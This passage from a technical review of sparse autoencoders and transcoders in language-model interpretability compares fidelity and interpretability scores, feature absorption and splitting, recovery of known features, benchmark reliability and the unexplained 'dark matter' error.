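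The on-off transcoders raised the prediction loss of the test model, SmolLM2-135M, more than ordinary ones did, but their average fuzzing scores were as good or better at every layer and every level of sparsity. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it was active, ordinary transcoders scored slightly better. In one layer, the on-off transcoder had features that were active on more than half of all tokens and had no discernible meaning, whereas no feature of the ordinary transcoder was active on more than 10%. The researchers suspect that the information from the weak activations had moved into these very frequent features.

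The weighted average is more relevant for most purposes, because someone reading the active features on a prompt will mostly see the ones that activate often. The unweighted average describes a typical feature in the dictionary.

Too much sparsity can also make features less specific. *MedSAE* (2025) applied SAEs to MedCLIP, a model for medical images, and measured how closely each feature tracked a single diagnostic class. Dictionaries with better reconstruction tended to have features that tracked classes more closely. Features generally became more specific to one class as the balance of sparsity and reconstruction improved, but below a certain L0 they became less specific again. The authors suspect that dictionaries this sparse are not expressive enough. A critical survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), recommends reporting sparsity, reconstruction,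 prediction loss and how well features separate meanings separately.

### Scores across sparsity, width and architecture

*SAEBench*, still the broadest comparison, trained more than 200 SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and of Pythia-160M, with seven architectures, widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. It scored 1,000 features from each SAE by autointerp. Lower L0 often gave better interpretability scores and higher L0 gave better reconstruction, so the expected trade-off appears when only sparsity changes. It recommends an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. However, a wider dictionary generally improved both interpretability and loss recovered in every architecture.

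In *Jumping Ahead*, human raters found the features of JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs about equally interpretable, even though JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs at the same sparsity. But each architecture received only 135 ratings, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. A gap of up to about 12 percentage points in the share of "yes" answers could be due to chance.

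Rajamanoharan and colleagues also ran simulation scoring on 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs. JumpReLU did slightly better than Gated on average, but scores varied far more within each architecture than between architectures. The test was too easy because the model predicted activations on the same passages it had used to write the description. Even an SAE with random weights scored above zero, though much worse than the trained ones.

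Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a larger difference when they changed what the dictionary was trained to predict. They trained SAEs on MLP outputs, and transcoders and skip transcoders on the same MLPs, all with TopK and the same training text. A language model wrote a description of each feature from 40 examples. It then judged 50 passages on which the feature was active, spread evenly over ten levels of activation strength, and 50 on which it was inactive. Each average covers about 500 features.

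| Model | Active features | Fuzzing score, SAE | Fuzzing score, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8% | 86.9% | 0.79% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4% | 89.5% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2% | 85.7% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5% | 84.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

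Skip transcoders were both more interpretable and more faithful in every row, and detection and simulation scores agreed. The same team scored everything with the same procedure, so the instability that van der Ben and colleagues found matters less here than in comparisons between papers.

Whether higher fidelity lowers interpretability can depend on the kind of dictionary, as the two rows for Pythia-160M show. Going from 32 to 64 active features made the SAE less damaging to the model's predictions but lowered its interpretability by almost three points. The same change improved the skip transcoder on both measures, though its interpretability rose by only half a point.

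However, the scores cover only the sparse features. The skip connection is a dense matrix that gets no description, and Paulo and colleagues left its interpretation to later work. It might be taking over the parts of the computation that are hard to describe. But this can't explain most of the gain in interpretability, because ordinary transcoders, which have no skip connection, already scored 85.4% on Pythia-160M with 32 active features. They raised the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE did, so the skip connection mainly improved fidelity.

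### Scaling up improves both

The strongest evidence against a simple trade-off comes from the cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) of Ameisen and colleagues. They trained CLTs of increasing size, starting from 300,000 features, for their 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. As the CLTs grew, reconstruction error fell in both models, while L0 stayed about the same in the 18-layer model and fell in Haiku. Two interpretability scores computed by language models also improved.

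| Model | Features in the largest CLT | Normalized error | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 11.5% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 21.7% | 235 |

The larger CLTs also trained for longer, so this experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training. It does show that using more computation can increase fidelity without worsening sparsity or interpretability scores. That is compatible with a trade-off at any fixed budget, because a bigger dictionary offers better combinations of fidelity and interpretability but you still have to choose among them. The comparison between the two models suggests that a larger model needs more computation to reach the same fidelity and sparsity. Haiku's CLT had three times as many features as the smaller model's, but it left nearly twice as much error and had more than twice as many features active per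 token.

Changes to the training method have mixed effects. *MetaSAEs* (2026) held L0 at 64 and added a penalty on features that can be made by combining others. The average fuzzing score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but the degradation in prediction loss caused by the SAE also rose, from 2.5% to 3.1%. This trades fidelity for interpretability, but weakly, since only 51.6% of the features scored higher than their counterparts in the ordinary SAE. Van der Ben and colleagues also found fuzzing the least dependable of the scores they tested. By contrast, *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) reports both lower error and better autointerp scores for an SAE on GPT-2 that divides its features among several experts.

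Letting more features be active at once is the easiest way to increase fidelity, but it often makes the features harder to describe. Higher fidelity does not seem to have this effect by itself.

### The gap between a feature and its description

An autointerp score depends on both the feature and its description, so a low score can result from a poor description even when the feature is interpretable. Ameisen and colleagues say their interpretations are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active. They generally trusted human-written labels more than automatic ones, but people made mistakes too.

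Their best illustration is addition, where they could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. One feature in Haiku was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The researchers had first thought it represented any sum ending in 5, based on what came next in ordinary text examples. The two descriptions fit much of the same text but imply different steps of computation. No such complete check exists for most concepts, such as the many ways of refusing a request.

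A feature can also be inactive on text that matches its description. One of Quirke and colleagues' on-off features got a perfect autointerp score with a description about the verb "search" and its variants, but the feature is inactive on the word "Search" in one of the passages they print for it.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured this kind of failure systematically. They took features that were active on a text, paraphrased the text and counted how often the same features were still active. They call this share sensitivity. They trained TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with three widths, from 3,072 to 12,288, and three values of $k$. Common features nearly always survived the paraphrase. For rare features, which are active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens, the number of selected features made a large difference:

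| $k$ | Average sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 |
| 64 | 0.591 |
| 128 | 0.497 |

Width had little effect. At the largest width, fidelity improved as $k$ rose from 32 to 128, with squared error falling from 1.35 to 0.89, but the features became less dependable.

The cause is TopK's cutoff. A feature just above the cutoff drops out if the paraphrase slightly raises a competing feature's activation. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, and those furthest above it less than 1% of the time. With $k = 128$, far more texts had features crowded near the cutoff.

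Some of these dropouts are legitimate, because a feature for a particular word should stop firing when the paraphrase removes that word. But Huang and colleagues partly fixed the problem by adding a training term that keeps a feature ranked above its closest competitors when the text is paraphrased. This raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.8 percentage points on new texts and barely changed reconstruction. At least some of the harm from a higher $k$ is therefore avoidable.

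### Features that become too narrow

Interpretability scores improve with width, but a larger dictionary also tends to break one general feature into several specific ones, which is known as feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but each candidate was active on only some of them. The features became less general as the CLT grew.

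Each of the narrow features may have a clear meaning, such as one type of sentence in which "during" comes next. Autointerp scores features one at a time, and narrow features are often easier to describe, so splitting can raise the scores. A dictionary can therefore score well even if it has no feature at the level of detail a researcher cares about.

Other tests in *SAEBench* do detect the problem. In one, a classifier has learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender. The experimenters set a small number of gender-related features to zero and check whether the classifier relies more on profession. This intervention works well if a few features contain the whole concept of gender. For most architectures, wider dictionaries did worse on this test even as their autointerp scores rose, and they also showed worse absorption.

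The Matryoshka SAE was the exception. It trains nested dictionaries of increasing size to keep general features alongside specific ones. Its reconstruction was somewhat worse than TopK's at the same sparsity, but at moderate L0 it came first on five of the benchmark's eight metrics. If interpretability includes having features at a useful level of generality, then lower fidelity came with higher interpretability here, which an autointerp score alone would not have shown.

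Ameisen and colleagues merge split features by hand in their attribution graphs. On a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers merged the three into one group. They acknowledge that this is laborious and probably loses information. A smaller CLT would need less merging, but it would capture less of the model's computation.

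### Whether interpretable features are more useful

If interpretability scores measure something important about a dictionary, one would hope that high-scoring dictionaries are also more useful in practice. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this for steering in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* Steering means adding a feature's direction to the residual stream to push the model's writing towards a concept. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 features each, covering three models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability with the *SAEBench* procedure, and scored steering by having a language model judge whether the text contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

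They then compared the SAEs in pairs to see whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Kendall's $\tau$, which is roughly the share of pairs where it did minus the share where it didn't, was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs.

This weak link may come partly from sparsity affecting both scores. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar L0, the average $\tau$ was 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero. The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs (0.54 at an L0 of about 50), and there was no clear link at an L0 of 160 or more.

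When they chose better features to steer with, $\tau$ fell to about zero. For each SAE, they picked the features whose amplification most changed the model's confidence about its next token, which improved steering by 53% on average over the best earlier selection method. The drop in $\tau$ makes sense because autointerp tests descriptions of the text that activates a feature, and these need not reveal what the feature does to the output.

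Quirke and colleagues found something similar by removing features instead of amplifying them. They sorted features into groups by fuzzing score, so that each group was active about equally often in total, and removed one group at a time. Removing a group did the same damage to the model's predictions in nearly every case. Only two groups with very high scores caused more damage when removed.

Simple baselines beat SAEs on several of the tasks in *SAEBench*, as they did in the two large evaluations that reduced enthusiasm for the method. This is not very surprising for detection. An SAE computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and they usually lose some. A classifier with direct access to the activation and plenty of labelled examples therefore has an advantage. The result weakens the case for using SAEs as detectors, but it is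 not direct evidence that their features are unreadable.

Peng and colleagues, who defend SAEs as tools for discovery, suggest using them to look for unsuspected concepts that bias a model's decisions or predict patients' health. This is a reasonable reply to the negative results, but it depends more on accurate feature descriptions. A researcher who steers with a badly labelled feature will soon notice that the model's output is wrong, whereas one who discovers a concept by reading a label gets no such warning. In the addition example, experienced researchers got the label wrong until they could check every case.

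## Whether good scores mean that the right features were found

Researchers can measure feature recovery, the match between learned features and true ones, only where they know the true ones, as in small hand-built models or artificial activations. For the latter, they choose a set of directions, decide how often each is present, add up the ones present in each sample and train an SAE on the sums alone. They can then compare each true direction $f_i$ with the closest direction $d_j$ in the learned dictionary:

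$$\text{recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \frac{f_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert f_i \rVert\, \lVert d_j \rVert}.$$

This score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so a perfect match scores 1. It compares only directions, so a feature with the right direction can score 1 even if it is active at the wrong times.

### When the correct dictionary reconstructs worse

The comparisons of sparsity and fidelity described earlier assume that L0 can be chosen freely, at some loss of accuracy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, the average number of true features present at once, and that an SAE with a lower L0 learns the wrong directions.

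Their smallest example has two perpendicular true features of length 1. The first is present alone on 40% of inputs, both are present on another 40%, and neither is present on the rest. The SAE has two directions but may use only one at a time. With the correct dictionary, it reconstructs the first feature perfectly when that is alone, but when both are present it has to leave one out, for a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.4. Now tilt the first direction towards the second, to $0.6 f_1 + 0.4 f_2$ rescaled to length 1. The error is now about 0.31 when the first feature is alone and 0.08 when both are present, so the average is

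$$0.4 \cdot \frac{0.16}{0.52} + 0.4 \cdot \frac{0.04}{0.52} \approx 0.154 .$$

The wrong dictionary has less than half the error of the right one.

The same thing happens with any number of features. Take two true features with strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, and tilt the learned direction for $i$ towards $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. On inputs where both are present but the SAE selects only $i$, the error from this pair is

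$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2} \approx m_j^2 - 2\varepsilon\, m_i m_j .$$

On all other inputs the error rises only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. For small enough $\varepsilon$ the gain is larger than the loss, so training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso confirmed this with five true features, of which two were present on average. They started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. When one true feature tended to occur with the other four, the directions for those four each picked up some of it. When it tended to occur without them, they picked up a negative amount of it, and when there was no correlation they didn't mix. The proof needs only that features sometimes occur together, probably because it uses a simplified SAE with no bias terms. A bias can make up for the average contribution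 of whatever the SAE leaves out. Only departures from that average remain, so mixing features helps only when they are correlated.

Negative mixing could be widespread in language models because most topics exclude most others. The researchers' example is a feature for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter.

In a larger test with 50 true features, 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered them all. At an L0 of 18, many features were still correct, but at 5 every one was wrong. The SAE trained at 5 still had a lower squared error than the correct dictionary under the same limit, 2.73 against 4.88. A plot of error against L0 would therefore lead a researcher to reject the correct dictionary. Raising L0 to 11 later in training didn't fully repair an SAE that had started at 2, but an SAE that started at 20 and was lowered to 11 ended with the correct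 features.

For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to estimate the correct L0 indirectly. Mixing makes learned directions more similar, so they looked for the L0 below which the average similarity rises sharply. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B this was around 200 to 250, and simple classifiers built on the SAE's features also worked best near that L0. By this estimate, most open SAEs have too low an L0, since theirs is below 100. The range of 50 to 150 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend, based partly on tests of the same model, is also too low.

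The estimate is rough. In one layer, the similarity was almost flat over a wide range of L0, and the researchers trust it more for ruling out values that are too low than for finding the best one. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed, so a single L0 may not suit every feature.

### Absorption

As the previous section explained, training for sparsity favours feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on inputs where a more specific one also represents it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this in an SAE trained on four true features, the first present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the four were independent, the SAE recovered them all. When the second occurred only together with the first, the SAE learned a combined direction for the pair and kept the first feature inactive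 on those inputs. This reduces the average number of active features from 0.40 to 0.35 without increasing the error. The learned direction for the first feature was still exactly right, so the cosine measure would count the feature as recovered even though it was wrongly inactive whenever the second was present.

They then found the same thing in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features. One feature seems to detect words that begin with S, and does so fairly well (an F1 score of 0.81), but it is inactive on "short", which has its own feature. The "short" feature is only about a fifth as aligned as the main feature with the direction that a linear classifier uses to recognise an initial S. However, it is active about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount in that direction.

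To check that the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set the "short" feature to zero while the model was naming the word's first letter. Zeroing it had a far larger effect than zeroing any other feature. The effect was no longer significant when they removed the S component from the feature's direction before zeroing the feature.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of open ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Features for initial letters made few false detections but missed many words at low L0, and did the reverse at high L0. No SAE matched the linear classifier at any setting. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature takes over. Karvonen and colleagues later found by hand cases that the original measure missed, and extended it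 to include partial absorption and cases where several features take over.

An autointerp test would rarely catch this, because its few random passages are unlikely to contain one of the absorbed words.

### Many true features in few dimensions

The artificial data in both studies were easy in one respect, because the main tests had at least as many dimensions as true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) put 3,200 true features in random directions into 100 dimensions, with 20 present on average. They gave each SAE the correct settings, 3,200 features and an L0 of 20. They tested TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK, which applies TopK's limit to a whole batch so that the number of active features can vary between inputs.

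When all true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three architectures explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a learned direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. BatchTopK had recovered all 50 features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test, so the correct L0 is not enough to recover true features when they are crowded together.

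In a second test, the true features ranged from very common to extremely rare, as they probably do in language. All four SAEs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three SAEs each recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

These percentages make the second result look worse than it is, because they count a feature present on three inputs in a million the same as one present on 6% of inputs. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features make up about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% make up nearly 99%. An SAE that finds only the common features can therefore describe much of what happens on a typical input. This reasoning doesn't apply to the first test, which three architectures failed even though no feature was rare.

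TopK's success may also be weak evidence about language models. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to the hard limit on how many latents can be active for each input, which leaves fewer alternative solutions, but they found no comparable advantage on real activations.

They also ran the four architectures on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark whose artificial features are hierarchical and correlated. Recovery here is the average cosine similarity between true and learned features.

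| Architecture | Variance explained, $k = 20$ | Recovery, $k = 20$ | Variance explained, $k = 100$ | Recovery, $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

The researchers cite these numbers as further proof that high variance explained can go with poor recovery, which is true of BatchTopK at $k = 100$. But the table also shows that variance explained was a decent guide to which SAE had found more features, even though it was a poor guide to how many each had found. At $k = 20$ the two measures rank the architectures identically, and at $k = 100$ they differ only on the order of two that are nearly tied. Letting more features be active also improved both measures for every architecture.

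### SAEs with random parts

Recovery can't be measured on real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual scores would notice if an SAE had been prevented from learning properly. They made three handicapped versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change, but the SAE still learns when each feature is active.
- In the frozen encoder, the directions that determine when a feature is active are random. The SAE learns only the activation threshold and what each feature writes.
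- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start random and may move, but the cosine with their starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, mainly with 73,728 features at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The probing test picks the single feature that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it, and measures how well that feature classifies them, where guessing scores 0.5. In the editing test, they transfer feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model places Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160 are averages over three training runs.

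| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In the paper's headline comparison, the handicapped SAE scored 0.87 against the fully trained SAE's 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, using whichever handicapped version did best on each test. No single version came close on all three tests, since the frozen decoder was best at probing but much worse at editing. Across layers, models and architectures, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 in probing and 20 of 30 in editing. With only three runs each, the remaining comparisons may have missed real differences.

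The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Each feature can therefore point substantially towards something real. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance that any soft-frozen direction is free to match a given true feature exactly, but the tests don't require an exact match. When the researchers raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, the scores fell only modestly, to 0.691 for variance explained, 0.637 for probing and 0.681 for editing.

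One possible reason interpretability scores stay high with a frozen decoder is that autointerp tests when a feature is active, which the encoder still learns. Freezing the encoder is the harder test, and only about 30% of features then scored above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5.

The near-ties show that high scores are weak evidence of correct directions, because SAEs whose directions are wrong by design can get them too. They don't show that a trained SAE is no better than a random one. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance, which helps every version at probing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method. They suggest training the three handicapped versions alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each test.

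Researchers can also randomise the language model instead of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Heap and others in which SAEs found features even in transformers with random weights. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so a feature that responds to one word can be readable there. Such a feature describes the text rather than anything the network learned. Readable features in a trained model could in principle be of this kind too, and interpretability scores don't distinguish them from features that reflect what the model learned.

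### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

If SAEs reliably found the true features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

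Two runs could disagree without either dictionary being wrong, because the model may have far more true features than a dictionary has room for, and each run could find a different correct subset. Two runs could also agree on a wrong feature. An L0 that is too low pushes training away from the correct directions whatever the starting point, so both runs could arrive at the same mixture of features.

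A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), makes the disagreement look less serious. It estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar one in another run. Most of what mattered for reconstruction and for the model's predictions came from stable features. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns such as particular word forms.

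They also found that unstable features tend to reflect the same low-dimensional structure in every run, even though the individual directions differ. For example, you can describe any point on a plane with two perpendicular axes, but the axes can be turned to any angle, so two people may choose different axes and still describe the same plane. When Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in which true features occupied several dimensions, SAEs could recover the right subspace but not a unique set of directions within it. No single direction in such a structure is the correct one, so labels on individual features imply more detail than the structure has.

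### How far to trust the benchmark

Most comparisons of SAEs rely on *SAEBench*. Chanin (2026) audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He first measured how much scores vary for the same SAE by scoring one Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds. He then calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is probably real.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
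|---|---|---|
| Probing, one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Probing, one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues used the five-dataset version of the probing test. Their headline gap of 0.03 is slightly below the smallest reliable difference for single scores, so the two SAEs may look nearly tied partly because the test is too noisy to separate them. The version with 113 datasets could easily have detected a gap of that size.

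The last two tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, have worse problems than noise. Spurious correlation removal is the test with gender and professions described earlier. In targeted probe perturbation, the experimenter removes features tied to one class and checks that only the classifier for that class loses accuracy. When the experimenter removed 500 features, scores on both tests fell as training went on, so a barely trained SAE scored higher than a finished one. Scores for spurious correlation removal also fell during training at the test's standard setting of 10 features in two of four SAEs.

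Chanin then trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features. At the standard setting of the spurious correlation removal test, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features removed, the correlation between test score and recovery of the known features was −0.64, so SAEs that recovered the features better tended to score lower. He recommends against using either test. This weakens some of the evidence in the previous section, where wider dictionaries did worse at removing gender-related features. The finding that wider dictionaries have more absorption doesn't depend on that test.

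Probing predicted recovery much better. When the task was to detect a single true feature, probe accuracy had a correlation with recovery of 0.70 using one learned feature and 0.76 using four. With 16, nearly every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate, although their recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the test could no longer distinguish good dictionaries from mediocre ones.

Telling similar SAEs apart was hardest. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores separated the four by more than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including probing with five datasets and one feature, a different SAE scored best with each seed. Researchers usually improve SAEs by small changes like this, so differences in a single run of the benchmark would mostly reflect the choice of seed.

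### What this means for the trade-off

Fidelity and interpretability scores are both proxies for whether the dictionary describes the units the model uses. Fidelity has been checked against known features, with mixed results. Chanin's audit did not check autointerp this way, because autointerp needs real text and artificial features have no meaning to describe.

A trade-off between the two scores can therefore accompany either better or worse recovery of the true features. Raising the L0 of a Gemma 2 2B SAE from 50 to 200 improves reconstruction and often lowers interpretability scores. If the estimate by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso is right, the higher L0 also makes the features less mixed, so the dictionary that looks less interpretable is closer to the truth. But a training method that lowers error while keeping L0 at 50 may do so by mixing features more thoroughly, which would make recovery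 worse. Which of these happens depends on how many true features are present at once, and nobody knows that for a real model.

A feature can also be easy to describe without being one the model uses. Some features in the handicapped SAEs have clear descriptions, such as words for kindness and other good human qualities, even though their directions could not freely adjust to the data. The model may also use units that have no short description in English. A researcher who accepts lower fidelity for higher autointerp scores gets features that are easier to describe, which helps anyone who has to read them, but the scores don't show that the model uses those features.

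## The unexplained remainder, or "dark matter"

Subtracting an SAE's reconstruction from the original activation leaves the error vector,

$$e(x) = x - \hat{x}.$$

Researchers call this remainder dark matter. Whether it is a permanent drawback of readable features depends on what it contains. A larger dictionary can add missing features, but it may not help with structure that no sum of a few features can express.

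### Three meanings of the term

Shi and colleagues point out that papers use "dark matter" for several different quantities. The most common is unexplained variance, the error vector's share of the variance in the activations. A second is unexplained behaviour, the change in the model's predictions when it runs on the reconstruction. A third is any step in the model's computation that no feature captures, which an attribution graph assigns to an error node. A perfect reconstruction would remove the first two but not necessarily the third, because an SAE could reproduce every vector exactly from directions that the model doesn't use as units.

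Unexplained variance can look tiny when it isn't. In many language models, a few activation values are so large that nearly all the variance lies along a single direction. If $w_1$ is that direction's share of the variance, and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained overall} \approx (1 - w_1) \times \text{unexplained elsewhere}.$$

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs with an L0 of 64 on ten models. For Qwen-2.5-7B, where $w_1$ is about 0.999, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the ten models, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%.

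An SAE can also leave more variance unexplained while better preserving the model's behaviour. *ReSAE* (2026) removes the part of the activations that a linear map can predict and trains SAEs on the rest. These SAEs explained less of the original variance than ordinary ones, but the model's prediction loss was lower when their reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers at once.

### Predicting the error from the activation

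The most detailed study of what the error vector contains is *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* by Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), which later passed peer review. They used open SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations, tested them on another 97,000, and measured success by $R^2$, the share of the variance in a quantity that the regression predicts.

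They first tried to predict the size of the error, $\lVert e(x) \rVert^2$, from the activation $x$. This worked well, with an $R^2$ between 70% and 95%, though less well in the first and last few layers. They then looked for a matrix $B$ that predicts the whole error vector, so that $Bx \approx e(x)$. The $R^2$ for this prediction ranged from 15% to 72% and fell as the SAE became wider or less sparse.

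This is odd, because training is supposed to make the error small. If a matrix $B$ can predict half the error from the activation $x$, then adding $Bx$ to the SAE's output would halve the error. But $Bx$ is dense, meaning that it depends on every number in the activation, and it provides no features to interpret.

The SAE error is not just a scaled-down copy of $x$, as it would be if SAEs only underestimated activations. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, but the cosine between the predicted error and the activation was about 0.5, and underestimation alone would put it near 1.

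Engels and colleagues call $Bx$ the linear error and $e(x) - Bx$ the nonlinear error. They measure the second as a fraction of the activation's total variance,

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\; \hat{x} + Bx\big),$$

where $R^2$ is now the share of the variance in $x$ that the reconstruction and the predicted error explain together. Suppose a small SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and $B$ predicts half of that. The nonlinear error is then 15% of the variance. If a larger SAE leaves only 22% unexplained but $B$ predicts just a third of it, the nonlinear error is still about 15%.

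In real SAEs for the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as width increased at a fixed L0, and all the improvement came from the linear part. In other layers, the nonlinear error seemed to decrease somewhat with width, though few SAEs were available to check. Nonlinear error was also lower at higher L0.

Multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error well, so the two did badly on the same tokens. As width grew, the linear error on those tokens shrank, but the nonlinear error hardly changed.

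Engels and colleagues extrapolated these trends to SAEs much larger than any they tested. In the extrapolation, the total error levels off somewhat above the nonlinear error, so some linear error also remains. The extrapolation deserves the same caution as the constant term in the scaling laws of Gao and colleagues.

### Testing the two parts separately

The split would be of little interest if both parts contained the same kind of thing. One test uses a property of sparse sums. Suppose a vector is a sum of perpendicular directions $y_i$ of length 1, each of which is either absent or present with a fixed strength $s_i$. Its squared length is the sum of $s_i^2$ over the directions present. Now take the probe $a = \sum_i s_i y_i$, which includes every direction. Then

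$$a \cdot x = \sum_{i\ \text{present}} s_i^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 ,$$

so a linear probe predicts the squared length perfectly. With varying strengths and slightly overlapping directions, the prediction is only approximate.

Across 329 SAEs, linear probes predicted the squared length of the original activations almost perfectly. They also predicted the squared length of the linear error better than that of the nonlinear error, which suggests that the linear error contains more of the features the SAE has not learned yet.

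For the second test, Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error. They used the error from a Gemma 2 9B SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large. The new SAE left 54% of the variance unexplained when trained on the linear error and 59% when trained on the nonlinear error. Automatic interpretability scores, averaged over 1,000 features, were about five percentage points higher for the linear error. These differences are in the expected direction but small. The nonlinear error still has a good deal of structure, since an SAE could explain 41% of its variance.

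In the third test, they added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction and ran the model on the result. Each part reduced the damage to the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a little extra benefit from the linear part. The nonlinear error therefore does affect the model's predictions.

### What the nonlinear error might be

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources. For a dictionary that has learned the first $m$ of the model's features,

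$$e(x) = \sum_{i > m} w_i y_i + \text{Dense}(x) + \text{Introduced}(x).$$

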